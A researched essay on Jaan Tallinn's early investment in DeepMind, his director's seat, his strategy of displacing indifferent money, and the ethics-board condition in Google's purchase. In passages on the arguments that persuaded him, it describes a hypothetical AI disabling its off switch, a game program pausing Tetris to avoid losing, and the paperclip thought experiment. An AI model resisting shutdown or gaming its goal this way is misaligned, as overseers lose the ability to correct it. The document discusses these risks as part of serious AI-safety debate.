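# Jaan Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind and his influence on its approach to AI safety

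## Who Jaan Tallinn is and how DeepMind was founded

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype, the internet telephone service, and has since spent heavily on reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an AI company, in London in 2010. Tallinn invested in its early years and sat on its board. Google acquired DeepMind in 2014 and agreed, as a condition of the sale, to set up an ethics and safety review board. Accounts differ on how much Tallinn influenced DeepMind's attention to safety, and the answer depends partly on what he and the founders believed before they met.

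DeepMind aimed from the beginning to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's profile for the magazine 1843, defines AGI as a hypothetical program that performs intellectual tasks as well as a person or better. The chess programs of the time could beat nearly everyone at chess but do nothing else, whereas a single AGI would also read physics papers and devise investment strategies.

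Tallinn was interested in existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In a 2015 conversation published by Edge, a website for scientists and writers, he distinguished natural existential risks, such as asteroids, from technological ones. He said that people have always lived with the danger from asteroids and that it is not necessarily growing, while the danger from technology grows as technology becomes more powerful.

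### Tallinn's path to concern about AI

Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia, studied physics, and spent about a decade writing computer games with friends from school. The same group then wrote the software for Kazaa, a file-sharing service, and later for Skype. He told Edge that he sold his shares when eBay bought Skype in September 2005. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) dates the sale to 2009, but that was the year he cut back his work at the company.

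He was looking for something else to do when he came across the online essay "Staring into the Singularity". Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist in California, predicted that machines more intelligent than people would end human civilisation within thirty years. *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 profile in Popular Science, dates his discovery of the essay to 2007, but in April 2026 Tallinn told the physicist Steve Hsu, on the podcast Manifold, that it was 2008 or perhaps 2007.

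Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand articles and blog posts, many of them on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, where they appeared in no useful order. Tallinn wrote a program to collect them, sort them by date, mark which links were worth following, and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. Reading them took Tallinn most of a year. He then emailed Yudkowsky, introduced himself as one of Skype's founding engineers, and wrote that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity".

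Tallinn and Yudkowsky met in March 2009 at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, a town beside San Francisco airport, and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn gave $5,000 to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the small non-profit where Yudkowsky worked. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Popular Science reported that Tallinn had given it more than $600,000 by 2018.

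Semafor reports that Tallinn recalled being a sceptic until that lunch-counter conversation. But the email suggests that he had accepted the main claim before his flight. The meeting seems to have convinced him to act on it; he told Hsu that afterwards he was "sold" on the need to do something.

### The argument that persuaded him

The argument is that an AI system far more capable than people could pursue badly specified goals at our expense, even without malice.

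Programmers give an AI system a goal, and the system searches for ways to reach it. The goal as written leaves out most of what people care about, because nobody can list all of that. These omissions do little harm while the system is weak, since it can find only the obvious routes. A more competent system finds routes its makers never considered, and some of these satisfy the wording of the goal while wrecking things it leaves out. Popular Science describes a program built in 2013 by the programmer Tom Murphy that learned to play Nintendo games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible uses the atoms in human bodies as raw material.

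Developers usually fix faulty software by releasing a better version once they notice the fault. Tallinn told Edge that he did not expect this to work for very capable systems. He argued that a system that can model what its makers will do can also work out that they have an off switch, and that it has a reason to disable the switch because it cannot reach its goal while switched off.

In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, Nathan Labenz asked Tallinn which early argument had persuaded him most. Tallinn named recursive self-improvement, which he had read about in Yudkowsky's posts and traced to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. If an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design, the improved version is better at making the next improvement, and the process could become too fast for humans to correct. Tallinn still found the argument weighty in 2018, though by then he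 also thought things might go wrong in slower, messier ways.

In May 2011, Tallinn spoke by telephone with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky wanted to know whether Yudkowsky's institute deserved donations. In the transcript and emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) released as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Tallinn put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits and gave at least a 10% chance that AGI would arrive within two decades. He compared his position to that of a patient with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even if this is not the ideal moment to start.

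Tallinn heard good objections from Amodei and Karnofsky in that exchange. The institute's notions of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI seemed to Amodei so vague that they might not apply to whatever people actually built, and he thought steps meant to prevent a disaster might cause one. Karnofsky argued more specifically that nearly all software works like Google Maps, which calculates a route and shows it to the driver but does not steer the car. He saw no reason why a very powerful AI should be different. It would predict the results of possible actions and report the best one, leaving people to decide.

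Tallinn answered that such an adviser would be unstable. Anyone could turn it into an agent by adding a short program that asked it for the best action and then carried it out, and rival groups would be under pressure to do this or to have it improve its own code. He thought it less than 10% likely, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be such an adviser, stay free of side effects and never help to create anything more dangerous. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position, and after six weeks of emails they left the disagreement unresolved. Developers now sell systems that carry out tasks on their own, and Tallinn described to Hsu coding agents that help to build their successors. This supports his view that people would not leave AI in an advisory role, but it does not confirm his odds of disaster, which depend on much more.

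### A mistaken chronology

In the Fortune article *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) tells the story in the opposite order, writing that Tallinn's experience as an early investor in DeepMind "first ignited his concerns" about superhuman AI.

This cannot be right, because DeepMind did not exist until 2010, and both Popular Science and Semafor place Tallinn's conversion earlier, in the reading and the meeting of 2007 to 2009. Those two articles rely largely on what Tallinn remembered years later, so the 2011 transcript is the better evidence. Speaking six months after DeepMind's founding, with no reason to tidy up the story, he said that Yudkowsky's institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. Kahn's sentence likens Tallinn to Elon Musk, another early DeepMind investor, and the error may have come from that comparison. A few lines later, Kahn likens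 the two men again, as early backers of OpenAI, but Semafor reports that Tallinn offered to fund safety research there and ultimately put in no money.

Tallinn's worry about AI came before his involvement with DeepMind, so it could be his reason for investing. If DeepMind had caused the worry, his investment would have been an ordinary bet on a promising company.

### DeepMind's founders

At 13, Hassabis was the second-best chess player in the world for his age, and he went on to design computer games. His own studio, Elixir, tried to simulate the politics of an entire country in one game but had to release a much reduced version, and it closed in 2005. That year he began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, because he wanted to know how the brain acquires knowledge before he tried to build a machine that could. TIME describes Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis,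 as a progressive activist. Legg, a New Zealander, was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, where he and Hassabis met in 2009.

Of the three, Legg was closest to the people Tallinn was reading. He came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, unaware that a physicist had used it five years earlier, and helped popularise it. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, to which Tallinn wrote his first cheque a year later.

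On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a public lecture, also called "Machine Super Intelligence", to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. The hosts were UKH+, a group of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The advance notice, *Machine super intelligence 31st October* (2009), ends its outline of the talk by asking whether building such a machine is a good idea. Legg's last slide bore on that question, and David Wood, who was there, wrote it up two days later. As Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports it, Legg made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

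- Desktop computers with a petaflop of computing power, a million billion operations a second, would be widely available.
- Researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network.
- Scientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops of the day. At that point an almost human-level program might suddenly go far beyond human level. The slide closed with the problem that there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI" by then, meaning no worked-out method for making such a machine safe.

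Legg had reason to expect fast progress. Earlier in the lecture he described MC-AIXI, a program that starts with no strategy for any particular game and had learned noughts and crosses and a simple Pac-Man from experience. He still wanted to build AGI despite the warning. In March 2010 he argued in a seminar that the structure of the brain offers useful design insights for AGI, according to the notice for Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). Wood had considered whether AI researchers could be persuaded to switch to safety work first, but thought it would be very hard because research went on independently in so many parts of the world.

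Hassabis wanted to address that difficulty by putting the best researchers in one place. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), in a passage reproduced in LessWrong's *Book review*, says that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but agreed with it that a single leading project gave the best chance of safe AI. He sometimes talked of gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded centre to work on nothing else. The passage does not date these conversations, so they are weaker evidence than the lecture for what the founders thought in 2010. Legg, at least, was certainly aware of the danger by then, because he had described it publicly a year before the company existed and well before Tallinn invested in it.

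### The first money

The founders needed an investor who took AGI seriously, and the place to find one was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped to fund. Hodson writes that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited. In August 2010 he spoke at the summit in San Francisco on "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", largely to get a minute with Thiel. A small logo on his opening slide was the first public sign of DeepMind.

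According to the Millicosm newsletter's *Book Review* of Mallaby's book, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Yudkowsky had persuaded Tallinn that AGI might kill everyone, but his introduction helped DeepMind, which meant to build AGI, find its first backer.

Thiel did not share Tallinn's fear. At the previous year's Summit he had said he worried more that the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline. He also liked unfashionable bets, and AGI was unfashionable in 2010. Hassabis formally founded DeepMind on 15 November of that year, and according to Hodson, Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million it initially raised.

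A young company that spends years on research before it sells anything has to keep raising money in rounds. In each round it issues new shares to outside investors at an agreed price. The first large rounds are usually called Series A, Series B and Series C. Each new issue reduces the fraction of the company that earlier shareholders own. If someone owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and the company issues 25 more to other people, their stake falls from 10% to 8%. To keep the same percentage, an investor has to buy more shares each time the company issues them.

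Large or trusted investors often also get a seat on the board. A board member who sits on behalf of an investor, called an investor director, has access to the company's accounts and plans, meets regularly with the founders, and votes on major decisions such as a sale. Investor directors do not control the company, because each director has one vote among several, and in Britain directors owe their legal duties to the company even when an investor has appointed them. Tallinn, who told Hsu that he has known Hassabis since about 2011, became both a shareholder and a director of DeepMind.

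## What Tallinn and the records say about his stake, motives and pressure on the founders

### When he invested and how much he owned

When someone wrote online that Tallinn and Thiel had funded DeepMind, Tallinn replied that he had taken no part in the first round, the Series A. He wrote that his investment fund had bought shares in Series B and Series C and had ended up with about 1% of the company.

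doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn*, a copy of his Wikipedia article, still repeats the mistake, describing him as a Series A investor in DeepMind "alongside Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and other early supporters". The next sentence is about Anthropic, where Tallinn did lead the Series A, so an editor may have carried the label over. Daily Research News' *Google Buys AI Start-Up DeepMind* (2014), a trade-press article from the week of the sale, is less specific. It lists Tallinn as an investor along with two venture capital firms, Thiel's Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures. That is true, but readers could easily take it to mean that all three invested similar amounts at the same time.

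British companies must notify a public register, Companies House, whenever they issue shares or change directors. The dates in Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* fit Tallinn's account. DeepMind issued shares on 25 February 2011, the month Luke Nosek of Founders Fund joined the board. Tallinn became a director on 23 December 2011. The company issued more shares five days later, and again in the first three months of 2012. It issued further shares in March, April, June and December 2013.

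These filings do not name the funding rounds. The February 2011 share issue appears to have been the Series A, and the issues around the turn of 2012 the Series B. The Series C probably came in 2013, but its date is the least certain because some of the smaller issues may have had another purpose, such as giving shares to employees. The timing of Tallinn's board appointment fits a Series B investment, since he joined ten months after Founders Fund did and within days of a new share issue.

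Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, a reprint of a Business Insider article, gives share counts from DeepMind's annual return at the time of the sale. The total was 16,406,358 shares. The article has no figure for Tallinn, so his row below shows 1% of that total.

| Shareholder | Shares | Part of the company | Seat on the board at the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
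| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | Luke Nosek |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | Himself |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | Himself |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | Himself |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | None |
| Tallinn's fund | about 164,000 | about 1% | Jaan Tallinn |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 13,126 | 0.1% | None |

The article's headline is right about each founder separately, but together the three founders owned 5,039,683 shares, about 31%, more than Founders Fund.

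Daily Research News estimated that Google paid $400 million to $500 million, Pulse about $600 million, and others $650 million. At those prices, Tallinn's fund would have received roughly $4 million to $6.5 million for a stake of about 1 per cent. This assumes that all shares ranked equally, but they may not have. Investors in start-ups often hold preference shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. According to Companies House, DeepMind filed a notice in December 2013 that it had changed the rights attached to some of its shares.

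Tallinn's one per cent of the votes would have mattered only if the other shareholders had split almost evenly. If each share carried one vote, the founders and Founders Fund together had about 58%, enough to pass ordinary resolutions, which in Britain need more than half the votes. The most serious changes, such as rewriting a company's constitution, need three quarters, so Founders Fund could have blocked those by itself.

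### His seat on the board

His board seat gave him much more influence than his shares did. From December 2011 the board consisted of Tallinn, Nosek and the three founders, who could outvote the other two whenever they agreed. In June 2013 Bart Swanson, an American executive, joined as a sixth director. Unless the company's rules gave somebody a casting vote, Tallinn, Nosek and Swanson could then have blocked a proposal by voting together, but they would have needed a founder's support to pass one.

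A DeepMind spokesperson quoted by Pulse gave a different account, saying that the founders "always held a board majority". But according to the list of directors, the founders held only three of the six seats in the last seven months before the sale. They also lacked a majority of seats for most of 2011, because Legg and Suleyman joined the board only at the end of that year. The spokesperson may have been referring to a private agreement that gave the founders extra votes, which would not appear in a list of directors.

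Tallinn's board seat is a little surprising, because investors with 1% of a company do not usually get one, and Musk's trust held three times as many shares without having anyone on the board. Tallinn may have represented a group of investors in his round, which would fit the description of him as a "former investor director" of DeepMind in SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a biography written for a Singapore conference on AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, describes him more vaguely as a "former investor in and director of" the company. His fund may also have owned more than 1% when he joined the board, with its percentage falling as DeepMind issued new shares.

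Or the founders may have wanted him in particular, because he was an engineer who had helped build Skype or because he took AGI and its dangers seriously. The last possibility matters most for the question of his influence, since founders who choose a director partly for his views are presumably willing to listen to them. The filings cannot show whether they chose him for that reason.

A director on a board of five or six has a good chance of being heard. In the 2026 interview, Tallinn told Hsu that each stakeholder at Anthropic had less and less of a voice as the board grew, and that it was hard to follow what was happening there without living nearby. When Hsu asked whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay releasing its powerful Mythos model, Tallinn said he had not done so directly. DeepMind's board was small, so being heard would have been easier there, but a director based in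 Estonia would still have been some way from the London office.

Tallinn left the board on 24 January 2014, as Google took over. Suleyman and Swanson resigned the same day. Tallinn had been a director for 25 months, and the sale ended any access the seat had given him.

### Displacing money

Tallinn feared AGI but put money into a company that was trying to build it. He told Semafor that his philosophy had been to "displace money that doesn't care". In an interview with Hsu, recorded after the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, he said he invests in AI companies to have a voice in them and to take the place of investors who are indifferent to the risks. He also said he tries not to speed the companies up, and is always a small investor for that reason.

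This strategy of displacing money rests on a view of markets he had set out in the conversation with Edge. He argued that technology has mostly turned out well because the market rewards developers whose products suit human values, but he did not think anyone could rely on that once a technology became powerful enough. An investor who looks only at the likely return would then go on funding something dangerous, and Tallinn counts funders among those responsible for a technology's effects. He also described himself as a convinced consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results. By that standard, judging his investment requires considering what would have happened to DeepMind without it.

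Suppose a company plans to sell £10 million of new shares and already has buyers for all of them. If Tallinn buys £1 million of the shares and the company sticks to its limit, other investors have to buy £1 million less. The company raises the same amount, but someone who worries about AI owns shares that would otherwise have gone to someone indifferent.

But the company might decide to raise £11 million instead. Then his £1 million doesn't replace anyone else's money, and the company can hire more researchers and buy more computers. Much the same happens if it had found only £9 million elsewhere and his £1 million fills the gap. If his money replaces only £700,000 of other people's, the company still has an extra £300,000 to help it build AGI sooner.

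Tallinn's name could also attract money. He told Edge that he had used his reputation to lend credibility to arguments about existential risk. Having a founding engineer of Skype as a shareholder could similarly make an obscure AI company look like a sounder investment, and the investors he attracted might not share his concerns.

It is hard to tell which of these cases applies to DeepMind, because the register does not show the size of its later rounds or how many investors it turned away. Money for AGI was scarce in 2010, as Hassabis's year-long effort to reach Thiel suggests. If it was still scarce at the end of 2011, Tallinn's investment probably added to the total DeepMind raised. By 2013 the company had well-known backers, and according to Pulse, Facebook was also interested in it before the sale. Money that Tallinn put in at that stage is more likely to have displaced someone else's.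 At about 1% of the company, his stake kept out very little money from investors indifferent to safety and probably did not speed DeepMind up much.

The two parts of the strategy conflict. To displace a lot of money, Tallinn would have to invest a lot, which increases the danger of speeding the company up. A small investment avoids that danger but leaves nearly all the shares with other people. His remark to Hsu that he is never a major investor fits DeepMind, but it is hard to reconcile with his leading Anthropic's $124 million Series A.

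So the case for the DeepMind investment depends mainly on access. Tallinn gained a director's seat for a sum that can hardly have changed how fast the company moved. The investment was worthwhile if he could use that access to make the company more careful, but otherwise he had only bought shares in a business he considered dangerous.

### The risk of adding to the race

Tallinn has raised the main objection to his own strategy, though about a different company. He told Semafor that he had mixed feelings when Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI to start Anthropic. He was glad to have a lab focused on safety, but said that "this is proliferation" and that another competitor could make everybody move faster.

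The objection has less force against his investment in DeepMind. The company already existed and had Thiel's money before Tallinn bought any shares, so he did not help to create a new competitor. He did help it grow, and others later took up its goal. The journalist Olson writes in *Supremacy*, her book on DeepMind and OpenAI, that Sam Altman set up OpenAI some years after DeepMind to pursue much the same goal, and that both he and Hassabis wanted to be ahead. No one knows how much of that race would have happened without DeepMind. An investor with a 1% stake would bear only a small part of the responsibility for it.

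Tallinn told Hsu that one lesson of the past decade or so was that AI safety research is "a double-edged sword", since companies quickly use almost any advance in it to make their systems more capable. Someone who understands a model better can also make it cheaper to run or better at its job. If he is right, even a director who persuaded a company to do more safety research might help it reach AGI sooner. Some of the research may still reduce the danger enough to outweigh the faster progress, but an investor cannot count every new safety project as a clear gain.

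The strategy also becomes harder as a company needs more money. Olson writes that Hassabis and Altman both believed at first that large technology companies should not have full control of AI, because such companies put profit before human welfare. Both men then turned to those companies because they needed more money and computing power than they could get elsewhere. Tallinn could afford to join a start-up's funding rounds, but not to pay for what DeepMind needed next. When Google bought the company, it bought out his shares along with everyone else's. In 2023 he told Semafor he thought his approach had failed.

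### What he asked of the founders

Tallinn's remark to Hsu about having a voice implies that he spoke up, but he was talking about AI companies in general. When Hsu asked, half joking, whether he visits Anthropic and yells at Amodei to stop, Tallinn said that he doesn't try because it wouldn't work. These remarks suggest that he expects little from telling founders to give up their main project, but they don't show what he said to Hassabis, Legg or Suleyman.

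Tallinn's 2011 exchange with Karnofsky and Amodei, about seven months before he joined DeepMind's board, gives a better idea of how he argues in private. He was patient with objections there, and may well have been as patient with those of DeepMind's founders. But this is an inference from his manner with other people, and the founders, unlike Karnofsky, had staked their careers on building AGI.

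Tallinn told Edge that after his first donations he also began "cross-pollination" between organisations concerned with existential risk, introducing people to each other so that their work would be better coordinated. He co-founded two such organisations: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark leads. He therefore knew many people whom DeepMind's founders might have found it useful to meet. However, he did not mention DeepMind in the Edge conversation, and his general habit of making introductions is not evidence that he introduced any particular person to Hassabis, Legg or Suleyman.

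Hassabis has described pressure from one early investor, Thiel, not Tallinn. In a talk at Google Campus in London, reported by Pulse, he said that Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley and had never before invested outside the United States. The founders eventually convinced him that there were good reasons to stay in London, and he invested. This account comes from a founder and concerns a definite request, so it is good evidence of how the founders dealt with investors. They were prepared to refuse the man whose fund became their largest shareholder, with about 27 times Tallinn's shareholding, so Tallinn could hardly have insisted on anything and would have had to persuade them.

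At least one of the founders, Legg, needed little persuading about safety. Shortly before DeepMind began, he suggested in an online discussion that a kind of venture capital company for AGI should back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress, while general ideas about safety developed in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

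Tallinn might have objected to the timing. If recursive self-improvement went as fast as he feared, a team that waited for serious progress might have very little time left. It would have been natural for the two men to discuss this, but it is only a guess that they did.

Neither Semafor's profile nor the Edge conversation describes a specific request that Tallinn made to any of the three founders, or how one of them answered him. This is only weak evidence that he made none. The public register does not include board minutes, and directors have a duty to keep company business confidential. Tallinn can also be discreet about such things. He declined to tell Semafor what he and Amodei had discussed as Amodei was leaving OpenAI, and the reporter had to rely on unnamed people for the reasons behind Anthropic's founding.

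There is better evidence that Tallinn's time among AI developers affected him. In 2015, the year after he left DeepMind's board, he told Edge that he had become "much more calm" about AI. He thought this might be because of his longer exposure to AI companies and the people in them, whom he knew to be well-meaning and of good integrity. He named no company, but DeepMind was very probably one of those he had in mind, since he had been a director there for two years. This is an odd reason for him to feel calmer, because the argument that first alarmed him does not require anybody to mean harm.

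## What reporters and negotiators say about the ethics-board condition

### The first reports

Tallinn stopped being a director of DeepMind when Google bought it in January 2014, and news of the ethics board leaked within days. The technology news site The Information published an article by Amir Efrati headlined "Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board". Efrati, who cited two unnamed people, wrote that DeepMind had pushed for the board, which would set rules for how Google could use DeepMind's technology.

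In *An Ethics Board Could Be Humanity's Salvation*, Bosker (2014) reported on 30 January that the Huffington Post had confirmed the story. A Google spokesman told her only that the company had bought DeepMind. She also quoted a 2011 interview in which Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century".

The leak is good evidence that the ethics-board condition existed in January 2014 and fairly good evidence that DeepMind asked for it, but it does not show who at DeepMind thought of it. People who leak the terms of a deal as it closes may know them at first hand, and they have not had years to embellish their account. They can still favour one side, and somebody at DeepMind would have liked readers to think the board was DeepMind's idea.

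Writing as outsiders, the ethicists Lin and Selinger (2014) assumed in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* that DeepMind had insisted on the board, and asked what the company was worried about. They also wondered about a link with Google's purchase of seven robotics companies the previous December, including Boston Dynamics, which had contracts with the American military.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told its supporters in a newsletter about Google's "rumored" ethics board. He named Legg as someone at DeepMind who took the risks seriously, and said Legg was far from the only one. The newsletter also advertised a lecture by Tallinn, one of the institute's donors, but did not connect him with the board. Muehlhauser might have heard if Tallinn had won the concession, but he was still calling the board a rumour, so he either had no inside account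 or chose not to share it.

### Why DeepMind was for sale

Large technology companies had begun competing for the few researchers who understood deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 80 people, describes an auction in which Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students sold their services. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. After the auction, he decided he had to sell the company.

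Legg told Olson that well-known people were calling DeepMind's researchers and offering to triple their salaries. Olson adds that the company was struggling to earn money. It had tried a fashion-advice website and had almost finished an iPhone game about a race to the Moon when Facebook made its offer. According to Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis and others for his book, Thiel had stopped putting in more money by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him.

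Hodson disagrees. He writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash, and that Hassabis planned to pay for research by designing games and did not need to sell.

A company that is losing its staff and backers usually has to accept the terms it is offered, because it can't afford to stay independent. Olson and Mallaby's version is more convincing because they describe specific difficulties, some of them recalled by people who were there. If they are right, DeepMind's bargaining power came mostly from having more than one rich company interested in it.

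### The talks with Facebook and Google

In Olson's account, Facebook made the first offer, about a year after it bought Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wanted DeepMind's researchers to improve the systems that choose what users see, so that people would stay longer and look at more advertisements.

Olson writes that the ethics board was Suleyman's idea, which he proposed during these talks. Suleyman, who had worked with non-profit organisations, suggested that a body separate from the company's directors should make sure the new owner used DeepMind's technology responsibly. Hassabis and Legg opposed the idea at first, but Suleyman persuaded them. Hassabis then told Zuckerberg that DeepMind would sell only if an ethics board had its own right to control any superintelligence the company created. Zuckerberg refused, and the talks broke down.

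According to ABS News Service, Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did. Turning it down is better evidence of their sincerity than anything they said later. But Mallaby gives another reason for the refusal. Hassabis had sounded out Zuckerberg and found that he considered AI no more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis wanted an owner who would fund AGI research for years, so by Mallaby's account Facebook was a poor choice even without the dispute over safety. It is therefore impossible to say how much money the founders gave up for the sake of the ethics board.

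Google was more promising. Its chief executive, Larry Page, was the son of a computer science professor, and he told Hassabis that he had seen Google as an AI company from the start. He flew to London, where the founders showed him a program that had taught itself to play the Atari game Breakout. They then set two conditions for a sale:

- Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.
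- Google's leaders had to sign an agreement placing any AGI that DeepMind built under the oversight of an ethics board.

The accounts differ on timing. ABS News Service reports that both Google and Facebook were pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012, whereas Olson writes that Google appeared only after the founders had turned down Facebook and Musk. Hodson writes that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating. If Olson has the order right, the founders had settled on the ethics board before they began talking to Google. An online comment from soon after the sale supports her account. The commenter recalled, but wasn't sure, that DeepMind had been considering such a board before Google bought it.

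According to Mallaby, Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, objected that the structure reduced Google's control. A company that buys another outright expects to control everything it has bought, but DeepMind wanted to exclude the most valuable thing it might ever make. Harrison's objection suggests that the committee was meant to do more than give advice, and as Google's negotiator he had no reason to make DeepMind's demand sound tougher than it was.

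Google gave way after several months. Olson attributes this to Page's idealism, since Page knew that the ethics board would make it harder to profit from AGI. Google also had a practical reason to agree, because it would immediately get some of the world's best researchers in exchange for a promise about AGI, which seemed a long way off in 2013 and might never exist.

### What Google agreed to

In 2019, Hodson was the first to report that the promise was a written contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the transaction told him that senior London barristers drafted it and both sides signed it in the year before the sale.

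When Google bought DeepMind, it became the only shareholder. A sole shareholder can normally appoint and dismiss the directors, and so decide what the company does with its inventions. But under the agreement, the ethics board would control the core technology if DeepMind created AGI. Hodson's source said this gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep hold of that technology.

Hodson also describes the arrangement more broadly, as preventing Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. That could cover everything the company invented, not only AGI. If the agreement covered only AGI, its effect would depend heavily on who decided whether a program was general enough to qualify. Hodson does not say how the agreement settled this.

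It is also unclear how independent the ethics board was supposed to be. ABS News Service describes an independent board of technologists and ethicists. Olson writes that Google and the founders had not decided who would sit on it when they made the deal, and that Hassabis and Suleyman meant to choose the members themselves. Another of Hodson's sources, someone close to both companies, said that all three founders had seats. Such a board could be independent of Google but not of DeepMind, so it would protect the public if Google were careless but be less useful if the founders were.

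The ban on military use was simpler. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis as saying that the sale agreement ruled out using DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". Olson and ABS News Service mention only military uses. Hassabis's version is broader, because much intelligence work, such as sorting intercepted messages, has no direct connection with weapons. He was closer to the negotiations than Olson or ABS, but he was also defending his record.

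Estimates of Google's price, from $400 million to $650 million, may differ partly because some include the extra money buyers often pay founders for staying on. Olson notes that Facebook's offer left such payments out.

### Who deserves the credit

Mallaby attributes the demand for independent oversight to Suleyman and Hassabis, and says Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for it. Olson agrees about Suleyman but says Hassabis came to support the idea late. ABS News Service attributes the demand to the founders as a group.

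Both men were speaking about a decade after the event, and both had reputations to protect. When Mallaby's book came out in 2026, Hassabis was facing criticism over Google's military contracts and had good reason to emphasize how hard he had fought for safeguards. Suleyman would naturally want to be known as the founder who saw the need for them. But Mallaby and Olson both give Suleyman the leading role, so it is fairly likely that he had it, although they may have relied on some of the same people.

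One of Suleyman's recollections is more convincing because it does not flatter him. He told Mallaby that he had invoked three backers in the negotiations: Thiel, Musk and Solina Chau, a co-founder of Horizons Ventures. A company with such rich supporters could plausibly refuse Google's money and stay independent. But Suleyman admitted that they "didn't really have our backs", so he was at least partly bluffing. Thiel's refusal to invest more supports his admission.

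Patrick Pichette, then Google's finance chief, remembers the talks differently. He told Mallaby that Google already shared DeepMind's worry about AI. If so, DeepMind was asking for something Google was ready to give. Harrison's objection suggests otherwise, though a company can worry about AI and still want to control it.

Page's views also fit badly with Pichette's memory. ABS News Service describes an argument between Page and Musk at a party in July 2015, eighteen months after the sale. Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete, and that the best would win. When Musk protested that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Google's chief executive does not seem to have been worried, though others at the company may well have been.

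Legg's claim rests mainly on his beliefs. Before the sale, he had publicly warned of human extinction, and Bosker and Muehlhauser both pointed to him to explain the ethics board. But if Olson is right, Legg opposed the board when Suleyman first suggested it. These positions may be consistent, because Legg feared that researchers would have no method for making AGI safe, and a committee that decides who owns AGI would not give them one.

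### Musk's reasons for investing

Musk's stated reason for buying DeepMind shares sounds much like Tallinn's. In a 2014 CNBC interview, he said he had not been looking for a return and liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" in AI because he thought the outcome might be dangerous. Fortune (2017) repeats the explanation, and AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017) reports that he gave it again to Vanity Fair.

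Musk and Hassabis had discussed the danger of AI over lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, before Musk invested. Olson, relying on Vanity Fair, writes that Musk said people would need to escape to Mars if AI got out of control, and that Hassabis replied with a smile that AI could follow them there. In ABS News Service's version, Musk was thinking of overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis brought up superintelligent machines, and Musk was speechless because he had not considered them. If that version is right, Hassabis helped to alarm Musk, who later became famous for his warnings about AI.

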